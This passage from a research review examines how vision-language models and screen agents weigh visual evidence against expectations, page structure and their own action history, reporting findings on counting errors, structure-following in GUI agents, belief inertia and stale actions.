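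Models usually follow the picture for color but often follow expectation for counts, most likely because the visual evidence for color is stronger. A blue strawberry is blue in every patch it covers, while a fifth leg occupies only a few patches, and the model has to find and count all five legs. If models weigh evidence roughly as Barua and colleagues found, an expectation too weak to override a plain color can still override an uncertain count. The strawberries also appeared on white backgrounds, without the surroundings that seem to strengthen the expectation.

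Alzahrani and colleagues looked for the cause of the counting errors in the models' attention. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 19.6% more. This could simply mean that some pictures are easier than others, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the score *z* from which the model computes the attention for each token in the counted region:

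*z*′ = *z* + log α

Attention is proportional to the exponential of *z*, so setting α to 2 doubles a token's weight before the model rescales the weights to add up to one. The researchers did this in a small share of the attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. In some runs, they also hid the rest of the image.

The intervention raised accuracy on the edited pictures by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. It added no new information about the image, so the models must have had some evidence they were not using. But the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap in accuracy between ordinary and edited pictures. It is also a best case, because the researchers knew where the counted parts were and chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

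Some counting errors are therefore fusion failures, but it is unclear how many. The isolated reading test doesn't work cleanly on these pictures, because any picture of a dog's legs also suggests a dog. The blurring experiment comes closest to that test, and it recovered only a few points.

### Whether reasoning brings the answer closer to the image

A model that recognizes a dog and answers "four" without looking further might do better if given time to reason. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by turning on the thinking mode of four open models, which lets them write out their reasoning before answering. On multiple-choice questions about the edited pictures, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 3.2 points. The gains were similar when the models supplied their own numbers.

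Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* that eight models trained to reason did worse across five benchmarks of visual perception than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. This was true at both sizes tested, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions. One model correctly reported a gray wall after reasoning at its normal length, but got it wrong when the researchers made it reason for longer.

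The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they changed different things. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on or off in one trained model. Liu and colleagues compared models with different training, so their result also reflects any damage from the extra training. Thousands of steps of mathematics training may make a model worse at describing photographs, even when it writes very little. Consistent with this, models trained only by reinforcement learning did better on perception than models first trained to imitate written reasoning.

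The test images differed too. Every edited picture in *CounterCount* has a tempting wrong answer, and brief reasoning may be enough to lower the model's confidence in it. Most questions in general perception benchmarks lack one, so reasoning has less to correct and more chances to introduce an error. The models in *CounterCount* were also about a year newer.

Liu and colleagues did vary the amount of reasoning within a single model, and their results were closer to those of *CounterCount*. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy on perception questions was highest with short or moderate reasoning, while mathematical questions benefited from more. When they kept the reasoning format but removed its content, accuracy dropped on both kinds of question.

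The cause of the decline is less certain. Liu and colleagues attribute it to falling attention to the image, but total attention is fixed, and each added word of reasoning takes some of it. The image's lower share may therefore be a side effect of length rather than the reason for the errors. One of their methods for lengthening the reasoning also altered the model's activations at every layer, which might itself contribute to the decline.

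Vo and colleagues found the same rise and fall on edited images. Accuracy peaked at about 40% on the questions they analyzed, then declined as models used more reasoning tokens. They did not control reasoning length, so the decline may only reflect that models reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. The share of usual answers also kept falling as accuracy declined, which means that models increasingly gave numbers that were neither usual nor correct. Measuring only how often a model gives the usual answer would make this look like better use of the image.

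Looking at a picture again may help more than reasoning for longer. When o4-mini could crop and zoom with code, its accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent. Its overall gain was only 1.9 points because it used these tools on just 30% of the questions.

### Where newer models stand

The 17% average comes from models that are now well over a year old. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored 30.72%, compared with 20.25% for the best of the original five. More than half of that improvement came from counting chess pieces, where GPT-5 reached 84.72%. Progress on one kind of edited picture may therefore be weak evidence of progress on others.

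*CounterCount* makes a more recent comparison, with two closed models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Both did worse on edited pictures than the best open models. But the researchers turned reasoning off for the main test, so Sonnet 5's 47.5% doesn't show the best it can do. It also doesn't show how well the larger models released later that year would do.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 models from late 2026 answered 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's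 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this exam, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam is somewhat harder than a random sample of easy questions because it uses only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 got wrong. Even so, the best current models read most simple pictures correctly.

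Models may still struggle when a task requires them to search an image systematically. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the 85 such problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%. The problems include counting enclosed regions and connected shapes, which have no well-known number for a model to recall, so memory is unlikely to explain these failures.

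Neither exam is designed to make the usual answer wrong, so a model could do well on Kelly and colleagues' questions and still report three stripes on a four-striped shoe.

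## Screen agents that believe the page code over the screen

A picture of a dog's legs suggests the usual answer by itself. Software interfaces avoid this problem because a button's label can be almost anything, so a model that can't read the label has no well-known answer to fall back on. Many interfaces also come with a written description of what they show, which an experimenter can change without changing the picture. This allows a cleaner test of whether an agent that can read its screen relies on what it reads there.

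### Two views of one screen

The written description is called the page structure. In a browser, it can be the document object model (DOM), the full tree of elements the browser builds from a page's code. It can also be the accessibility tree, a shorter list of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers use to describe the page to blind users. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field for weight that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. Phones and desktop operating systems have similar trees.

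Agents can use the structure to fill gaps in the screenshot, and the screenshot to fill gaps in the structure. *Tactile* (2026) points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to a working button. The structure often records this, and it lets an agent choose "element 12" instead of estimating where to click. But *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) describes a phone agent that couldn't find the red hang-up button from text alone. In a case from *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page. An agent with screenshots recognized the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong place, while an agent with the accessibility tree tried to use the page behind the dialog.

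Some developers therefore give agents both the screenshot and the page structure. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes one common design, in which software draws boxes on the screenshot and links each one to an entry in the DOM. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agents and found that 58% used only screenshots, 15% only structure and 27% both.

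Commercial browser agents also read page structure. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page, the agent in its Atlas browser uses ARIA tags, which are labels and roles that web developers add for screen readers, to interpret pages. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists one permission for reading web page text and another that covers screenshots.

### How the two drift apart

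An agent's software may capture the structure and the screenshot at slightly different moments, and a price can change in between. In *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022), workers compared 59,555 Android screens with their structures. On 37.4% of the screens, they found at least one element in the structure without a valid counterpart in the screenshot. Some of these elements were invisible, some had outlines that only partly covered the visible object, and others were grayed out in the background.

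That figure probably overstates how often an element is missing. For *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang and colleagues had two people check 250 of the flagged elements, and both judged the same 114 to be absent from the screen. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since a misaligned or grayed-out element can still be visible.

Structures are often incomplete as well. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. About 43% of the elements its rules counted as needing a text description had none, although some of these were probably decorative images that didn't need one. A missing description matters less here than an outdated one, because it leaves the agent to rely on the screen instead of giving it a competing answer.

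Bad evidence about the screen often causes agents to fail in practice. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in their 40 agents and traced 88 of them to evidence that was missing, wrong, stale or incomplete. Some of these did not involve page structure. For example, a tool that reports the wrong screen size can also mislead an agent.

### Changing one source at a time

The agent gets the page structure from text in its prompt, not from training. No model has learned that a "Reservations" button is usually labeled "Budget Truck", so a conflict between these labels, unlike the four-striped logo, doesn't measure the strength of a prior. It still tests whether the agent's belief follows perception, because changing only the page structure would not affect a belief that came from the screen.

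Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to 735 test cases, which they call probes, from real websites, phone apps and desktop programs. Each probe combines a screenshot, a structure and a multiple-choice question about one element. The correct answer is always what the screen shows.

| Type of probe | Number | Origin of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | Edited structure |
| Icons, images and switches on phones | 50 | Edited structure |
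| Icons and text labels in desktop programs | 60 | Edited structure |
| Text on live websites | 225 | Already present |
| Phone elements that may be missing from the screen | 250 | Already present |
| Visible phone controls | 30 | None, for comparison |

In the Reservations example, the researchers first give the model a screenshot and a structure that both say "Reservations", to check that it can answer the question. They then remove the structure, to check that it can read the label from the screen. Finally, they restore the structure but edit it to say "Budget Truck". The last condition differs from the first only in that edit, so if the answer changes to "Budget Truck", the edit must be the cause.

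Other conditions remove the screenshot, hide both sources or alter the label in the picture. In one control, the researchers redraw the original label in the screenshot to check that editing the image doesn't change the answer on its own. Software scores every answer by exact match.

The main result is the Perception-Fusion Gap:

PFG = (1 / |C|) ∑ᵢ 1[ *ŷᵢ* = *bᵢ* ], summed over the probes *i* in C

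C is the set of probes the model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. For each probe *i* in C, *ŷᵢ* is the model's answer when the screenshot and the page structure conflict, and *bᵢ* is the wrong value in the structure. The bracket equals one when *ŷᵢ* and *bᵢ* match and zero otherwise.

Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 labels correctly from the screenshots. With conflicting structures added, it gives the structure's answer for 45 of those 90 labels and for 8 of the other 10. Its gap is 45 divided by 90, or 0.50. The 8 don't count because the model couldn't read those labels from the screenshots. Counting every time the model followed the structure would give 53 out of 100, which would mix perception failures with fusion failures.

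On the 120 web-text probes, all seven models that could see the screenshots had a substantial gap:

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Accuracy from the screenshot alone was between 0.85 and 0.93, and the gaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. GPT-5.4 read the screenshots most accurately of the seven models, but it gave the answer from the page structure for about half of the labels it had read correctly.

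### Lucky guesses and unstated instructions

A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so some of the correct readings may be guesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.86, which is what a model would score if it could read 72% of the labels and guessed the rest. About one in six of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. If it followed the structure on all of those, its gap on the labels it could read would be only about 0.16.

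A stricter check makes this explanation less likely. Zhang and colleagues showed the four open models only a tight crop of the target and counted a label as readable if the model got it right from the crop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.93 on the crops. Its gap on the readable labels was 0.34, or about 0.29 after the same worst-case correction for guessing. The other open models' gaps also changed little.

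People almost never made this mistake. Two annotators saw both the screenshot and the structure for 120 of the edited probes, and they followed the structure 3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators' task was to pick the value on the screen, while the models' prompt was neutral about which source to trust.

GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Telling it that the screenshot was the authoritative source cut its gap on web text from 0.51 to 0.05. Putting the image before the structure in the prompt alone lowered its rate of following the structure from 0.55 to 0.24. Much of its gap therefore comes from how it resolves an ambiguity in the prompt. This is still a problem if an agent's developer didn't anticipate the conflict. A similar instruction, tested as a mitigation, barely reduced wrong clicks by the open models.

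### Conflicts on unedited pages

The edited labels might be stranger than anything on a real page. To test this, the researchers crawled 38 live websites and collected 225 elements whose DOM text differed from the on-screen text. They scored the four open models on the 182 elements whose on-screen value passed a separate check.

Most of these conflicts did little harm. When the DOM contained a screen-reader label or tooltip that differed from the visible text, models followed the DOM at most 8% of the time. But when it contained an old value of a clock, counter or price ticker, they followed it on 38% to 88% of the probes. One likely reason is that a tooltip and a visible label serve different purposes, so both can be right, whereas nothing in an old price shows that it is out of date.

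Only 42 probes from 11 sites had outdated values, so these rates are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the lowest rate, the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.25. The rates also apply only when a conflict already exists, so they don't measure how often an agent would encounter one on an ordinary website.

A related error occurs when the page's structure lists something that the screen doesn't show. In the Save example, "All changes saved" might stay in the structure after the notice has disappeared. The test for this error used the 114 phone elements that people had confirmed as absent. Three of the four open models reported the missing element as visible in 75% to 99% of these probes. Even when they had correctly noticed its absence from the screenshot alone, they still reported it as visible 63% to 98% of the time. Qwen3-VL-30B did much better, reporting missing elements as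 visible only 19% of the time.

### Deleting the conflicting value

A page's structure contains a lot of text besides the edited label, and any of it might affect the answer. To isolate the label's effect, the researchers took Qwen2.5-VL-7B and set the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) to zero for only the tokens that spelled the conflicting value, such as "Budget Truck". They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers.

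They located those tokens in 41 of the 53 web-text probes where the model had followed the structure. Deleting them restored the screen's answer in 63% of cases, compared with 3% for deleting the same number of random structure tokens and 2% for deleting an equally long phrase that didn't conflict with the screen.

The deletion supplied no new information, so the model must have been able to use the label on the screen in most of these cases. In the remaining 0.37 of cases, it kept the wrong answer even without the conflicting value, so copying that value doesn't fully explain the errors. The effect was similar in OS-Atlas-7B, at 0.56 against 0.05 for random deletion, but weaker in InternVL3-8B, at 0.30 against 0.08.

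The researchers couldn't alter GPT-5.4's embeddings, so they removed the value from its prompt and kept the surrounding structure. The model then gave the structure's original answer 14% of the time, down from 55%. Pruning other parts of the structure or changing its format made almost no difference.

They also used gradients, which estimate how sensitive an answer is to each input token, to argue that the models process the image before overriding it. The image tokens had about as much influence when a model followed the structure as when it followed the screen. This is weaker evidence than the deletion test because it doesn't show what information the model took from the image.

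### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the same conflict changes what an agent does. They used AndroidWorld, which runs apps on a simulated phone, and MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks in a real browser. The agent had to click the element with a given label. It received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and positions, and answered with a number from the list.

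To make the list conflict with the screen, the researchers swapped the target's text in the list with another element's, but left the screenshot and positions unchanged. Three open models made errors on at most 5% of the probes when the list was correct. When the text was swapped, on 80% to 100% of the probes they clicked the element that had the target's text in the list. On the phone, 25 of 36 checked taps led to the wrong page.

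Clicking correctly is harder than reading a label, because the agent must find the label on the screen, estimate its position and match that position to an entry in the list. The high error rates therefore reflect both the agent's trust in the text and the difficulty of this matching.

Results from GPT-5.4 help separate the two. The researchers grouped 120 conflict probes by the label the model reported. It clicked the wrong element on 65% of the probes where its stated belief matched the structure, and on 26% of those where it matched the screen. On every other probe, it found no matching element. A correct belief therefore made a wrong click less likely but never led to the right one. An agent that must choose from a corrupted list may be unable to act on what it sees.

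The researchers then kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the phone screens the same and varied only how the agent specified its target:

| Way of specifying the target | Follows the structure in a conflict | Error without a conflict | Error with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinate | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Element identifier | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Number in the list | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Text label | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

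Using coordinates largely prevents the agent from following the wrong label, but this model's coordinates often miss the target. By these figures, choosing a number from the list produces fewer errors overall unless conflicts affect more than about 46% of actions. Aguvis-7B, which specializes in giving coordinates, made errors on about 20% of the phone probes with or without a conflict. Compared with the same list-based agent, it would lower that threshold to about 18%.

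Giving a coordinate also does not protect an agent from elements that exist only in the structure. When the researchers added such an element to the list and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to click it, the model gave a coordinate on 84% of the probes, even though the screen showed nothing there. It may have copied the position from the list.

### Recovering after a wrong first step

The researchers tested whether agents could recover from a wrong click if the next screen revealed the mistake, using 62 MiniWoB++ episodes of up to six clicks. They swapped the labels only at the first step and left every later screen and structure correct. The three open models succeeded in 77% to 86% of episodes without the swap and in 21% to 29% with it.

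The models recovered more often on tasks that normally took only one click. After a first click that followed the page structure, they still completed 41% to 63% of these tasks, but at most 3% of tasks that normally took two or more clicks.

These tasks may make recovery unusually hard. In 30 of the 62 episodes, the agent had to click buttons in a set order, so a wrong first click may have made it impossible to follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as committing to an unrecoverable branch. An agent on an ordinary website could often go back and try again, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would notice that it needed to.

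### Where the effect weakens

In the phone-widget probes, the structure described an icon, image or switch as a text label. Five of the seven models followed the screen on 80% to 98% of these probes, so they do not simply copy whatever the structure contains, whether pictures or words. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B, followed the structure 58% and 60% of the time.

OS-Atlas is trained to act on lists of interface elements, and the researchers conclude that this kind of training teaches a model to trust structure. That is plausible, but it rests on one model. The desktop results were also less clear. GPT-5.4 followed the screen on 68% of those probes, and InternVL3-8B did so on only 20%. Some desktop buttons contain both an icon and text, so the correct answer was debatable. On the 46 probes where both annotators confirmed the answer, GPT-5.4 followed the structure only 13% of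 the time, but InternVL3-8B still followed it 74% of the time.

Relying on structure is sensible when the screen is hard to read. In another test, the researchers blurred the target until Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 54% of the time, close to chance. Giving it a correct structure raised its accuracy to 95%. When the structure was wrong, the model followed it on 84% of the blurred probes and 45% of the clear ones. For InternVL3-8B, these rates were 92% and 72%. Both models relied less on the structure when they could read the screen, but still followed it far too often.

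This pattern fits Barua and colleagues' finding that models weigh text and images by how much evidence each provides. One of their datasets consists of document images, which, like screenshots, contain a lot of small text. Qwen3.5-4B favored these images over a conflicting passage when they were sharp, but a mild blur was enough to make it favor the passage. If the same holds for screenshots, shrinking them to save tokens could make an agent more likely to follow an outdated page structure.

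As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The closest independent test of the effect is an earlier study, *Words or Vision* (2025), which uses written passages instead of page structure. *Words or Vision* found that models usually followed the text when it conflicted with an image, and called this "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues attribute such results largely to the text being stronger evidence. The Perception-Fusion Gap can't show whether they are right, because it records which source a model follows without measuring how strong each source is.

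Larger models don't reliably do better. Qwen3-VL-30B was far less likely than Qwen2.5-VL-7B to report missing phone elements as visible (0.19 against 0.99), but its gap on web text was more than twice as large (0.71 against 0.30). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that scale alone won't fix the problem. But the two models belong to different generations, so differences in training may explain both changes.

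Most of the evidence comes from four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The three OpenAI models were tested in June 2026 on only the original 310 probes, which don't include the live websites. The results may not apply to the larger models released later that year.

Agents that receive only screenshots can't make this error. Most of the agents that Shao and colleagues examined work this way, and *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, uses only screenshots in its main tests. But relying on the screen can cause other errors. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents only screenshots of shopping, travel and news pages, and changed how one item looked without changing its content. Giving the item a colored background raised its average click rate by 11.7 percentage points.

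## Expectations formed during a task

An agent's expectations can come from outside, as with an outdated page structure, or from its own actions, which are added to its prompt as it works. After the agent clicks Save, for example, the click recorded in the transcript suggests that the file was saved. If the save failed, the agent has to use the next screenshot to correct that expectation.

### The knife on the countertop

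Wang and colleagues give the example of a household agent that needs a knife. The environment reports one on the countertop, but the agent writes "I still need to find a knife" and searches elsewhere. They use the term *observational neglect* for cases where an agent receives relevant feedback but continues reasoning as if it had not. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, neglect was the most common failure in unsuccessful runs. It affected both agents that were only prompted and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

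By design, the study uses only text, which isolates belief updating from eyesight but leaves open how often agents neglect screenshots.

### Probing a belief before and after an action

To find out what an agent believes, Wang and colleagues add a yes-or-no question to its transcript, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They read the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Because a question's wording can favor one answer, they also ask it with an empty transcript and subtract the result:

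β = [ ℓ_yes(*h*) − ℓ_no(*h*) ] − [ ℓ_yes(∅) − ℓ_no(∅) ]

*A* = *y* β

Here ℓ is a score, *h* is the transcript, ∅ is the empty transcript, and *y* is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The researchers treat a positive *A* as a correct belief, a negative *A* as a wrong one, and the size of *A* as a rough measure of confidence.

Suppose there is a knife on the countertop and the probe question is whether there is one. If "no" beats "yes" by 3 with the transcript and by 1 without it, β is −3 + 1 = −2, and *A* is also −2, which counts as a wrong belief. But if "no" had won by 1 with the transcript and by 3 without it, *A* would be +2, even though the model would still answer "no". Strictly, the sign of *A* shows whether the transcript moved the model toward the truth. In a check on 100 cases, the probe result matched the agent's next written thought at least 92% of the time,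 so it seems to track what the agent assumes next.

Probes at three moments in 100 cases of neglect gave the pattern that the researchers call belief inertia:

| Moment | Newest item in the transcript | Probed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Previous observation | Near zero |
| After the action | The action itself | Strongly wrong |
| After the feedback | New observation | Slightly better, still wrong |

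The result in the last row is partly due to case selection, because the researchers chose cases in which the agent's reasoning ignored the feedback. The middle row is more informative because the agent learned nothing about the household between the first two probes, so its own action must have produced the wrong belief. This likely happens because actions in training data are usually followed by their intended results. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happened" after an invalid command, and a model that has seen many successful commands may give that message too little weight.

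To test whether the wrong belief causes the failure, the researchers added a description of the true situation to the transcript. The probed belief became positive, and the agents succeeded much more often, so they could plan well enough when given the facts in this form. However, the description may have done more than change the belief, since it could include facts that the ignored feedback did not.

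The inertia persisted in 95% of the cases even when the researchers kept only the last two turns, which included the contradicting feedback, so a long transcript doesn't explain it.

### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues propose a routine called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). Before each action, the agent writes what it expected the last action to do, then whether the observation confirms or contradicts this, and then a revised summary of the situation. The next step starts from this summary instead of the full transcript. In the knife example, the summary would record the knife's location, so the agent would have no reason to search for a knife.

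An agent can follow this routine from a prompt alone, or developers can train it to do so. The researchers tested both approaches on ALFWorld, VirtualHome (household chores) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). The table gives success rates on types of tasks absent from training. DeepSeek V3.2 had only a prompt, which already told it to reason before every action. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

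| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.2 | With EVU | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | With EVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| VirtualHome | 12.8% | 13.6% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% | 52.8% | 70.8% |

The prompting gains in the table, three more tasks out of 134 on ALFWorld and one more out of 125 on VirtualHome, are too small to prove much. EVU helped more when the agent otherwise wrote no reasoning, raising its ALFWorld score from 42.3% to 47.6%, but ordinary reasoning without EVU reached the same score. Across all the setups tested, prompting raised scores by about 3 points on average and training by about 11.

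More reasoning by itself doesn't account for the improvement. On ALFWorld, an agent told to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens than one using EVU and succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%). A shorter context may account for much of it. MEM1, a method that condenses the history but doesn't compare expectations with results, scored 64.9% on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. If it used the same model as the GRPO agents in the table, condensing the history could explain about 12 points of EVU's 18-point gain there.

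The "estimate" is also not a true forecast, because the prompt shows the agent the new observation before asking what it expected. The researchers describe the estimate as a prediction made before the agent processes that observation, but the agent could adjust it to fit the result. A stricter test would have the agent write its estimate before the software reveals the result.

### Repeated moves in visual tasks

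*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them from 2025, on 17 interactive visual tasks, including mazes, jigsaws and a simulated robot arm. After each action, the model received a new image and a short text message about the action's effect. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the failures in each run. More than 60% of runs contained action looping, in which the model repeats nearly the same action without making progress. On maze tasks, models ignored visible signs of progress in up to 70% of runs. In one maze, Claude Sonnet 4 moved left and was told it had hit a wall. Nine steps later it returned to the same spot, wrote that it was "back to this position", and moved left into the same wall.

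These figures don't show whether the models ignored the images or misread them. When the researchers drew four of the tasks in text characters, GPT-5's success rate often rose three- or fourfold, and looping fell sharply on all but one. Many of the repeated moves may therefore have come from models that couldn't read the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 80% of the start and goal images in one puzzle to be identical when they were not. GPT-4.1 may also have misread some of the images it was labeling.

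Text feedback helped, since the average success of all four models tested fell when the researchers removed it. But the maze example shows that even a plain sentence can fail to change what a model does next. Models tended to do better with about four recent turns than with the full history, which fits the idea that EVU helps partly by shortening the context.

### After a mistake on a screen

An agent that misses a correction can still recover if it notices the problem later. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) took successful runs by computer-use agents, went back to a point partway through, pushed the agent off course, and tested whether it could restore the earlier state. The screen had to match the earlier one, and replaying the rest of the original actions had to complete the task. The replay catches hidden changes, such as an altered setting, that a screenshot would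 miss.

Agents that continued with the task rarely restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to return to a given state raised success by 17.86 percentage points on average, so agents have some ability to do this that they don't use unprompted. The problem is probably smaller than the low unprompted rates suggest, because an agent can sometimes fix a mistake without going back, for example by typing the right file name over the wrong one.

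Adding explicit recovery to whole tasks had small and mixed effects:

| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. But recovery can plausibly do harm, because an agent that tries to go back then expects to see the earlier screen. In one case, the agent was supposed to return to an open font menu, but a terminal window covered the screen. The agent scrolled down to find Times New Roman as if the menu were still there.

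Some developers try to prevent such mistakes by showing the agent screenshots from earlier tasks. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, using GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A language model labeled the failures, and one task could have several. "Planning errors" include assuming that a failed action succeeded.

| Memory | Success | Planning errors | Misread screen | Missed hidden controls | Misplaced clicks |
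|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Full method | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots slightly reduced errors about the state of the screen but made errors in acting more common, which Choi and colleagues attribute to irrelevant detail. Cropping the images to the part that mattered for each action helped. Their full method also narrows the search for relevant memories and shows the agent examples of recovery when a detector flags an error. The method greatly reduced misread screens, but it combines these changes, so the drop can't be credited to any one of them.

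In one case, an agent using the VLC media player opened the correct dialog to stream a video, but misclicked the Play button and assumed it had finished. Cropped memories of successful actions didn't correct this assumption. With the full method, which adds recovery examples, the detector flagged the error, and the agent reopened the dialog with a keyboard shortcut and completed the task.

### Right for the screenshot, wrong for the screen

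An agent can also use its latest screenshot correctly and still act wrongly, because the screen has changed since. In a color-matching game, one agent chose to click a cyan swatch. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then the swatches had rotated and an orange one was in that position. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call this a *stale action*, one that was valid on the screenshot the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen when the software carries it out:

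*v*(*aₖ*, *oₖ*) > *v*(*aₖ*, *s*(*tₖ*))

The function *v* is 1 if an action is valid on a given screen and 0 if it isn't. Here *aₖ* is the action, *oₖ* is the screenshot, and *s*(*tₖ*) is the screen at the moment of the action.

On 100 OSWorld tasks, Su and colleagues classified 17.4% of one agent's steps and 17.2% of another's as stale. Their logs don't record whether an action was still valid, so they counted every step in which any part of the screen changed significantly before the action, even if the only change was a notification in a far corner. When they counted only changes around the target, the rates fell to 1.2% and 1.1% of the actions aimed at a particular spot.

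Neither measure matches the definition exactly. A button may change color and still work, while a dialog elsewhere on the screen may block a click without changing the target. The lower figures are probably more accurate for ordinary desktop tasks, because most changes elsewhere on the screen don't affect a click.

Stale actions are more common on pages that keep changing. The researchers turned off their system's final check before each action and ran it on 49 web tasks with games, live dashboards and similar content. The target had changed in 15.9% of aimed actions. The rest of the system was still running, so this isn't the rate for an unmodified agent.

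A screenshot can also come too early. On OSWorld, 9.6% and 11.4% of the two agents' steps relied on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing. In the Save example, such a screenshot might still show "All changes saved" just before "Save failed" appears. The agent would then wrongly report success even though it had read the screenshot correctly.

To distinguish these faults, a developer needs the screenshot the agent used and a record of the screen when it acted. If the action conflicts with the screenshot, the agent misread or neglected it. If the action fits the screenshot but not the later screen, the screenshot was out of date. The difference affects the choice of fix, because making an agent reason longer about each screenshot may reduce neglect but also gives the screen more time to change. Su and colleagues instead use a small second model that watches the screen while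 the agent reasons.

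## Tool results that do not change the answer

Some VLM agents can crop a screenshot when they can't make out a detail. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and software cuts the region out, enlarges it, and adds it to the transcript as a new observation. The model can then answer or crop again. Cropping should help with small details, and it leaves a record of which regions the model selected, but that record explains the answer only if the answer depended on the crop.

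### Crops that miss the target

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked what such crops contain on V\*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, such as what material a glove is made of. GPT-4o judged whether each crop showed anything the question mentioned. DeepEyes, an open model trained to crop, produced at least one relevant crop for only 57% of the questions it answered correctly. For a similar model, Pixel Reasoner, the figure was 43%. The models must have answered the rest of these questions from the full image or from hints in the text.

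The gap was wider on HRBench-8K, which uses larger images. DeepEyes answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and made a relevant crop on only 6.7%.

CodeV, the model that Hou and colleagues trained with a reward for relevant crops, combined a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of all V\* questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes, although the two models were equally accurate. But a relevant crop may not affect the answer. When the researchers masked, replaced or removed the crops, CodeV changed its final answer on only 8% to 10% of the questions.

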